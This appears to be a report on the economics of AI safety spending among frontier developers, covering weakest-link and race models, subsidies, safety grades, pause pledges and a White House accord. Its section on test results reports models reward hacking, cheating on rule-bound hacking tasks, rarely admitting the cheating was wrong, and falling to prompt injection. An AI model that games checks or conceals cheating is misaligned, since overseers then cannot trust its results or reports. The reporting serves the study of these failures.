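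AI safety depends partly on developers' total effort, partly on the best single effort, and partly on the weakest. Published research on controlling models can help every developer, so total effort counts, or the best effort if one breakthrough is enough. Protection against misuse depends more on the weakest effort, because someone who wants help with a weapon can go to the developer with the poorest filters.

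The following illustration uses invented numbers. Three firms would lose 20, 10 and 5 in a disaster. The probability of disaster is e^(−S), where S is the safety effort that counts, and each unit of effort costs 1. A firm with *v* at stake stops paying when one more unit would reduce its expected loss by exactly what the unit costs:

v × e^(−S) = 1, so the risk it accepts is 1/v.

| What counts | Who pays | S | Probability of disaster |
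|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort of three firms | The firm with 20 at stake | 3.0 | 5% |
| Weakest effort of three firms | All three, equally | At most 1.6 | At best 20% |
| Effort of a single firm with all 35 at stake | That firm | 3.6 | 2.9% |

If safety depends on the firms' total effort, the largest firm invests until the risk falls to 5 percent. Another unit of effort would then be worth only 0.5 to the middle firm and 0.25 to the smallest, so neither invests anything. If safety depends on the lowest effort by any firm, the smallest firm stops investing when the risk falls to 20 percent, and any further effort by the others would be wasted. The risk could also stay above 20 percent, because a firm that expects its rivals to do less has no reason to do more than they do.

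A merger of all three firms reduces the risk to 2.9 percent only if the merged firm runs a single lab. If it kept three labs, any of which could cause the disaster, it would have to pay for each improvement three times. It would then stop investing in safety once the risk fell to 3/35, or 8.6 percent.

Inequality between firms lowers the risk if total effort counts, but raises it if the weakest effort counts. If the same 35 were split equally, each firm would have 11.7 at stake and would accept a risk of 8.6 percent, compared with 5 percent under the unequal split if total effort counts and 20 percent if the weakest effort counts. The merged firm with three labs would also choose 8.6 percent. This helps to explain Hirshleifer's finding that people fall less far short of the ideal amount when the weakest effort counts, and further short when only the best does. Harrison and Hirshleifer strongly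 confirmed this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. Frontier developers differ greatly in size, however, so the result for equal firms is only limited reassurance.

A newcomer with little to lose is also much more dangerous when safety depends on the weakest firm's effort than when it depends on all firms' total effort. A fourth firm with 2 at stake would raise the risk to at least 50 percent in the first case but leave it at 5 percent in the second.

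The largest firm may be unwilling to pay for safety even when safety depends on the firms' total effort. Varian shows that a firm can gain by moving first and refusing to contribute. Suppose there are only two firms, the ones with 20 and 10 at stake. If the larger firm can commit to spending nothing, the smaller one pays until the risk is 10 percent. The larger firm then expects to lose 2, whereas paying for safety itself would bring its total cost to 4. It would prefer to pay only if it had nearly five times as much at stake as its rival.

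All of these outcomes carry far more risk than the public would want. If a disaster would also cause losses of 1,000 to everyone else, the best level of risk for society would be about 0.1 percent. Even the merged firm with a single lab would accept about 30 times that risk.

### Safety and performance from the same budget

In the illustration, a firm can buy safety without falling behind, but a developer that uses chips for safety research cannot use them to improve its models at the same time. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice. Each firm buys computing power and uses an amount *x* for safety and *y* for performance. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are

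p = B × yᵝ and s = A × xᵅ / pᶿ.

A and B measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how much it gains from more computing power. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. *s* expresses safety as odds, so an *s* of 9 means a 90 percent chance that the firm does not cause a disaster.

As in the Tullock contest, a firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses *d* if there is one. Jensen and colleagues consider one case in which any firm can cause a disaster and another in which only the winner can. They computed the firms' best strategies for many combinations of values, which is good evidence about how the model behaves but doesn't prove that the results always hold.

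Cheaper computing power for everyone can make identical firms safer or more dangerous. If a firm doubles both *x* and *y*, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 6.4, and the chance that the firm avoids causing a disaster drops from 90 to 86 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 10.7, and the chance rises to 91 percent. Jensen and colleagues find that raising the price of computing power makes identical firms safer only if θ is greater than α/β. A programme of cheap chips for every developer would therefore be risky, because nobody has measured θ.

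A large enough subsidy to a single firm can make disaster very unlikely. Once its rivals can hardly compete, the favoured firm no longer needs to devote most of its computing power to performance, and it can use the cheap computing power to become very safe. A smaller subsidy can have the opposite effect, because it intensifies the race without deciding it. The result also holds only if the firm wants performance solely to win. A developer that wanted powerful AI as soon as possible for other reasons might spend the subsidy on going faster. A government that provided such a large subsidy would also create the single dominant developer that Hadshar and Davidson warn against.

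With a moderate subsidy, it matters which firm the government helps. In one example, one firm is twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and the government can halve either firm's price of computing power. If powerful systems are fairly hard to make safe, helping the more productive firm is best, because widening its lead lets it spend more on safety. Helping the weaker firm would narrow the gap, and both firms would spend less on safety. If powerful systems are even harder to make safe, subsidising neither firm is best.

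The advice reverses if safety measures reduce performance only a little and any firm could cause a disaster. Both firms are then willing to invest in safety even when they are evenly matched, and the main danger is that the weaker one will skimp on safety to keep up. Helping the weaker firm reduces that danger.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, government help for the more cautious firm, meaning the one that believes safety is harder to achieve, can backfire. If the two firms' beliefs differ only a little, this help often makes a disaster more likely. Helping the cautious firm is better if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other firm thinks safety is almost effortless.

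They also consider a firm that is cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster. Aid to this firm puts pressure on its less cautious rival, which responds by cutting safety. In a hypothetical case, the cautious firm has a 95 percent chance of avoiding a disaster and its rival has an 85 percent chance, so the chance that both avoid one is 81 percent. If aid raises the first figure to 97 percent but pressure lowers the second to 80 percent, the combined chance falls to 78 percent. Aid to the less cautious firm could work better, because it relieves the pressure on that firm, and the cautious firm is less willing to cut safety in response. In one of the computed examples, where one firm loses twice as much from a disaster as the other, aid to the less cautious firm is better at every value of θ.

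This is a problem for anyone who wants governments to back the most responsible developer. Frontier developers differ in how much they worry about catastrophe, but the leading ones all say they take it seriously, so the case where they differ only slightly may be the relevant one. However, the model leaves out conditions on the aid. A government that paid for specific safety work would have less reason to worry about how the firm spent the rest of its budget.

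### How much caution a lead can buy

A leader can be careful up to the point where its caution would let the next firm overtake it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) discusses the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model in which every team knows the others' capabilities. In that version, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its capability minus that of the second-ranked team.

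Suppose the leader chooses a safety level *s*. The second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 lets the leader be 20 percent safe, a lead of 0.4 lets it be 80 percent safe, and a lead of 0.5 or more lets it be completely safe. Only the lead over the closest rival matters, so the leader could become much safer if the second-ranked team left, but not if a team further behind did. In early 2026, three developers were within about three months of each other on Epoch AI's index, which would leave the leader little room for safety.

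A leading developer can still pause temporarily. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training after a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Such a breach gives a developer an immediate reason to stop, whereas the theoretical models are about caution before anything has gone wrong.

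Whether the leader slows down also depends on what the follower will do when it catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader's models are exactly as capable as safety research can handle, and the leader can slow to the pace of that research while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe and the leader gains from having waited. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than it would have by racing from the start, which is enough to deter it from slowing down. A leader that is already far ahead of safety research keeps racing even if its rival would cooperate, because safety research would take too long to catch up.

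Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5, but unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback for the winner, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

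Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. But the odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after their rival had made one. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

The effect of being ahead is much less certain than the effect of a rival's unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test the effect of being ahead, and it was statistically significant in only one of their two main versions of the analysis. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. The participants were also not running companies. The experiment is better evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals than that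 a lead makes a developer careful.

If a careful leader slows down and nobody follows, the safety gain may not last. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that the least cautious developers might increasingly have the most powerful systems, although it adds that more socially responsible developers may also have more talent and resources. This risk gives a careful developer an argument for staying ahead, but every developer can make the same argument about its rivals.

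### The safety that customers buy

Customers can also pay for safety, because they don't want a product that embarrasses them or leaks their data. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, published in October 2026, models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The provider and the agencies can both reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

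The provider's safety training helps every agency, whereas an agency's own training helps only itself. If the provider collects *n* examples and an agency collects *k*, the agency's cost of serving a customer is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where *b* measures how expensive accidents are and β how quickly more data prevents them. ρ is less than 1 because general safety training only partly carries over to an agency's own work.

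The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it can charge more for a safer model. It usually invests less than would be best for the industry, because bargaining gives it only a share φ of the gain. If agencies pay a subscription and also do some of their own training, the provider collects only φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times the ideal amount of safety data, which is a quarter of the ideal when φ and ρ are both 0.5. Agencies tend to invest more than would be best for the industry, partly to win sales from each other.

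The model has only one provider, but it suggests that if commoditisation forced that provider to sell at its running cost, its share of the gain would approach zero, and so would its commercial reason to pay for safety training. Businesses might make up some of the shortfall, but each would have to do its own training. A few profitable providers could therefore do more of this kind of safety work than many providers selling at cost.

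These results concern frequent, fairly minor errors. The model explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, where the commercial incentive for safety is much weaker. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses fabricated answers to illustrate the difference. Fabricated answers put customers off, and a developer that eliminated them would gain a large advantage, so competition encourages this work. A developer that makes a rare catastrophe less likely has little to show its customers. Basic safety research is also expensive, and rivals can use the results. Large profits from reliable products therefore do not guarantee spending on the most serious risks.

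CNAS distinguishes four markets for AI with different demands for safety. Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so they give developers more reason to invest in safety. Consumers often know much less than the developer about a product's dangers, and its use may also harm other people. The fourth market is a developer's own use of its models, for example to improve ad targeting. No outside customer can refuse to buy an unsafe model in this market, and governments may know little about what the developer is doing.

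On this view, a developer that gets most of its revenue from businesses, such as Anthropic, should face more pressure to be safe than one that relies on consumers or advertising. But businesses mainly want protection from their own losses. Government customers don't always want more restraint. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow certain uses of Claude. Internal use may be the most worrying of the four because, as AI does more of the developers' research, a model can be valuable to its developer before any customer has seen it.

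### Conditions on state support

Where customers will not pay for protection against catastrophe, governments can make it a condition of support. The effect of that support depends on whether safety is determined by the firms' total effort or by the weakest firm's effort. In the earlier illustration, if total effort counts, paying half of the largest firm's safety costs cuts the risk from 5 to 2.5 percent. Paying half of the smallest firm's costs does nothing, because that firm would still leave the work to the largest. If the weakest effort counts, paying half of the smallest firm's costs lowers the lowest achievable risk from 20 to 10 percent, and helping the largest firm has no effect. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, find that lowering even one contributor's costs benefits everyone in this case, even when contributors don't know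 one another's costs.

An unconditional grant would not make the smallest firm any safer, since another unit of safety would still cost it more than it gained. A modest grant could make the firm safer if it lost the money for missing a safety standard. Suppose the government wants all three firms to reach 8.6 percent, the best level for them as a group when the weakest effort determines overall safety. Meeting this standard would leave the smallest firm about 0.28 worse off, so a grant slightly larger than that would be enough. The two larger firms would gain about 1.7 between them, so they could afford to pay the grant themselves.

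Expecting an unconditional rescue has the opposite effect. If the smallest firm expects the government to cover half of its loss in a disaster, it has only 2.5 at stake, and the lowest possible risk doubles to 40 percent. Expecting a rescue therefore weakens a firm's incentive to be safe as well as to cut costs.

Liability can enforce a safety standard, but only some liability rules work. Varian finds that making firms pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careful, generally fails when safety depends on the firm that makes the least effort. A better rule sets a level of care and makes a firm pay the others' losses only if it fell short. Even then, the threat is weak if the firm doesn't have enough money to pay, and useless if no courts survive the disaster. A government that supplies chips or contracts can act earlier by withdrawing them when a developer fails an inspection.

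CNAS recommends attaching basic safety and security conditions to approvals for AI infrastructure. It also wants governments to favour safe products in their own purchasing, and to require developers to disclose certain severe risks, particularly from models they use internally. Approvals may influence developers more than contracts do, because every large developer needs data centres and few depend on sales to the government.

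Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, would set minimum precautions for all of them. This could suit risks that depend on the least careful developer, because the others would share the cost of its accidents and so have a reason to check on it. However, insurers have little past data for pricing such risks. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although the company did not fund the research.

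Jensen and colleagues suggest offering cheap computing power to firms that commit to a certain level of safety, but they leave the details to later work. They also describe research by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager in which a leader shares some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race. This works only if the two are not too close in capability. A government could support such a deal, which would reduce the pressure on the leader but also remove a competitor.

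Another possible condition is a minimum share of computing power for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the chips should come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

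Gan's lab begins with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. If all the capability chips can serve customers once that research is finished, the customers' share rises to 95 percent, so customers lose less by giving up chips for safety now than by waiting longer for that increase. If none can, the share stays at 45 percent and capability research should give up chips too. The dividing line is 63.5 percent. In Gan's scenario with a single lab, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent if customers give up about two months' worth of services.

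The cheaper source of chips for safety work changes if a lab already uses most of its chips for research. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its computing costs did not go to serving paying customers. At that level, Gan finds that taking chips from capability research is cheaper than taking them from customer service, even if customers could later use every chip the research frees. A condition that let the developer choose might therefore lead it to take chips from customer service, the more expensive source, because a developer in a close race would rather slow its service than its research.

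Inspectors would also have trouble checking the share. Cloud companies can tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. The same experiment can make a model both more reliable and more powerful, and a developer that would lose its support for missing the target has a strong incentive to classify it as safety research.

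## What frontier firms do about safety now

There are almost no accounts of what each developer spends on safety, so most of the evidence comes from grades, tests and promises. Such accounts could show whether the developer with the most at stake does most of the safety work, or whether no developer does much more than the least careful one.

### What developers disclose

No frontier developer appears to publish its total safety budget or the share of its computing power that goes to safety. The 5 percent in Gan's model is an assumption.

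Frontier AI developers disclose little about how many people work on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), asking how many technical staff they had in teams focused on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Z.ai's team works on product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of the three gave headcounts.

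The largest sum in the survey answers comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI. It has promised to invest $25 billion in health research and "AI resilience", including at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. Even if all of that $1 billion went to safety, it would equal only about 3 percent of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. Because the money is the foundation's, it is also weak evidence of how the company divides its own staff and chips.

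OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their safety tests only after many of the company's own teams had started using the model. This supports CNAS's worry about developers' internal use of their models.

### Grades from outside experts

The index, published in July 2026, is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. It covers eight of the eleven frontier developers, leaving out ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax, and adds Mistral. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, with an A worth 4.0. The table shows the overall scores and the grades in three of the areas.

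| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
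| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Almost every company does worst at existential safety, which means preparing for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. This is as one would expect, since companies have only a weak commercial reason to prevent catastrophes.

The grades partly measure how much companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it must take companies' statements as true. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, where the evidence includes model tests, but worse on safety frameworks, where the evidence is what a company has published. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey.

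Two of the 37 indicators also reward agreement with the institute. One is whether a company answered its survey, and the other is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. These two could hardly explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI, but they make small differences in score less meaningful.

### Why test results do not measure spending

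Tests of finished models don't depend on what companies choose to disclose. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests, including one for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7.

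A model's cheating rate is a poor measure of its developer's safety spending. In Gray Swan's tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, the highest of the rates cited here. Small differences mean even less, because a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent.

The ranking also changes with the test. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, two other Google models did best, with 2.3 and 2.5 percent of attacks succeeding. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports attack success rates of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent for a model from Nvidia, which helped Gray Swan develop some of the tracker's tests.

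CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also measures cheating but gives much higher figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75 percent for Gemini and 78 percent for Grok. Muse Spark had the second-lowest rate, so any OpenAI model on the list cheated more often, although OpenAI did best in Gray Swan's test. The two tests may have covered different OpenAI models.

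Britain's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models on hacking tasks with explicit rules, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates of 11.4 to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's models and 7.8 to 9.1 percent for Anthropic's. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

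A developer's cheating rate can depend more on how it trains its models than on how much it spends on safety. A common training method rewards a model whenever a program can verify the result, which also teaches the model to find results that merely pass the check. A developer could reduce cheating by using this method less, without hiring more safety researchers, while another could spend heavily on protecting its models from theft without changing its cheating rate. Customers also dislike agents that fake their work, so a low rate may reflect ordinary product development.

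### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' promises are better evidence of how competition affects them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its safety commitments. In February 2026 the company removed from it a commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

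This is what the race models predict, but Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm models showed that a conditional promise can still have value. The developers' current offers set much more demanding conditions than the promises in those models. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic and OpenAI would support a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company has promised to pause first, and the proposals don't specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

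Anthropic then slowed down a little anyway. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

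The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals haven't stopped. For example, if Anthropic would have reached a dangerous capability two weeks before OpenAI, even a complete six-week halt by Anthropic would postpone the capability's first appearance by only two weeks.

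The announcement is still evidence against the simplest race models, in which no developer slows down alone. It came soon after Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion, so it fits the idea that a developer in a strong position can be somewhat more cautious. OpenAI's cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra fits that idea less well, because OpenAI was behind in revenue at the time.

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

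Four days later Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. If rewarding results encourages cheating, a limit on perplexity could shift effort towards a riskier kind of training.

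### Whether a slowdown protects incumbents

Critics told NPR that a freeze applying to all developers could lock in the leaders' advantage.

Safety rules can add to that advantage, because much of their cost is fixed. If audits and documentation cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 10 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but less than 0.1 percent for one that earns $80 billion.

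A pause's effect on the gap between leading firms and followers depends on who has to stop. If a follower is six months behind and only the leaders pause for six weeks, the gap shrinks to about four and a half months. A ceiling on capability would help followers even more, because they could keep improving until they reached it while the leaders waited. The leaders' models would then lose much of the advantage that justifies their higher price.

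OpenAI's proposal could favor either the leaders or their followers. Followers would gain from the ceiling, but the leaders would probably find it easier to prove that their safeguards were good enough to pass it, and they might help write the test. A government or independent body that set the standard and paid for small developers' audits would remove much of this advantage, though small developers would still need to build the safeguards.

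### What antitrust law allows

Any such agreement between competitors carries legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating on safety, even when it would clearly help. Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on this in 2024. The customers' lawsuit over an alleged slowdown deal makes the concern less hypothetical.

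Some kinds of safety cooperation between AI developers are easier to defend under antitrust law than others. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. The models were already public, so neither company had to reveal future products. Developers can also share accident reports or agree on technical standards. A joint pause is much harder to defend, because an agreement to hold back better products looks like an agreement to restrict output, one of the main things antitrust law exists to prevent.

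Concentration increases the antitrust risk of a pause. Three leading developers could negotiate one more easily than eleven, but their agreement would also look more like a cartel. Felstead proposes new laws modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing, along with clearer guidance from regulators. Legal protection for a pause would leave less room for abuse if it covered only a defined safety threshold and ended on a fixed date.

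### The White House Accord

The main joint commitment so far does not address the speed of development. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

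The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

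The signatories will also meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and, as Gan notes, no limit on speed. Its four layers don't include a minimum budget or a level of risk at which a company must stop. If an auditor finds a serious flaw, the company's own board decides what to do about it.

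The accord covers all five American frontier developers, including xAI, which had the lowest grade among them. If safety depends on the weakest effort, raising xAI's standards could improve safety more than further work at Anthropic. But no Chinese developer signed, so the accord leaves out several other developers with poor grades.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the accord as saying that it may make sense to turn its measures into law. But at the signing, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there was probably no second place. Developers who believe him have a strong reason to treat the accord's audits as all they need to do.

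### Simulated races with people and language models

Real developers' choices are hard to interpret because so much else changes at the same time. In August 2026, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play an AI race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had used with people. An unsafe move is faster and earns more in that round, whatever the rival does. The player in front at the end wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything, and the risk rises with the share of rounds that player played unsafely. If the maximum risk is 60 percent and the winner played unsafely in half the rounds, the chance of losing everything is 30 percent.

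The researchers compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with 340 from people. The table shows how often each chose the unsafe move in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People varied far more than any one model. Claude Sonnet 5, like the people, responded mainly to a rival's last move. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the stakes, playing unsafely in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

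Adding rivals had no consistent effect on how often the models chose the unsafe move. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. This is weak evidence about how the number of firms affects safety, because larger races also had different payoffs and longer instructions.

The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested a small model that was not one of the seven, and it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Unsafe choices also depended on the instructions, rising by 50 to 98 percentage points when a model was told that its company's executive liked risk rather than avoided it.

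OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano behaved very differently, so the table does not show that Anthropic is careful or Google reckless. The experiment is more useful as a warning against using language models to predict how companies will behave than as evidence about the companies.

### Size, customers or conviction

Visible safety effort is concentrated in Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They have the three highest grades in the index and had the most computing power at the end of 2025. This fits the prediction that firms with more at stake do more of the safety work, but it fits the weakest-effort theory poorly, since the leaders do much more than xAI.

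Size alone cannot explain the scores. Anthropic also came first in the previous edition of the index, in late 2025, when it earned far less than OpenAI. Meta had almost as much computing power as Anthropic but scored half as many points. xAI had more computing power than any Chinese developer but scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

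Customers may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and Meta depends on advertising. If business customers were the main reason for Anthropic's lead, the lead should be largest in the areas those customers care about, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Anthropic is clearly ahead of OpenAI, which has many more consumers, on current harms, but both have a D+ for existential safety.

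Conviction best explains choices that cost money and please few customers. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost government business, and it delayed its next model though no incident had forced it to. But it had also dropped its promise to pause development even if its rivals did not, and a reputation for caution may help it sell to banks and hire researchers. Its motives probably overlap too much for outsiders to separate while it is winning customers. They would learn more from how it acted if a less careful rival began to take those customers.
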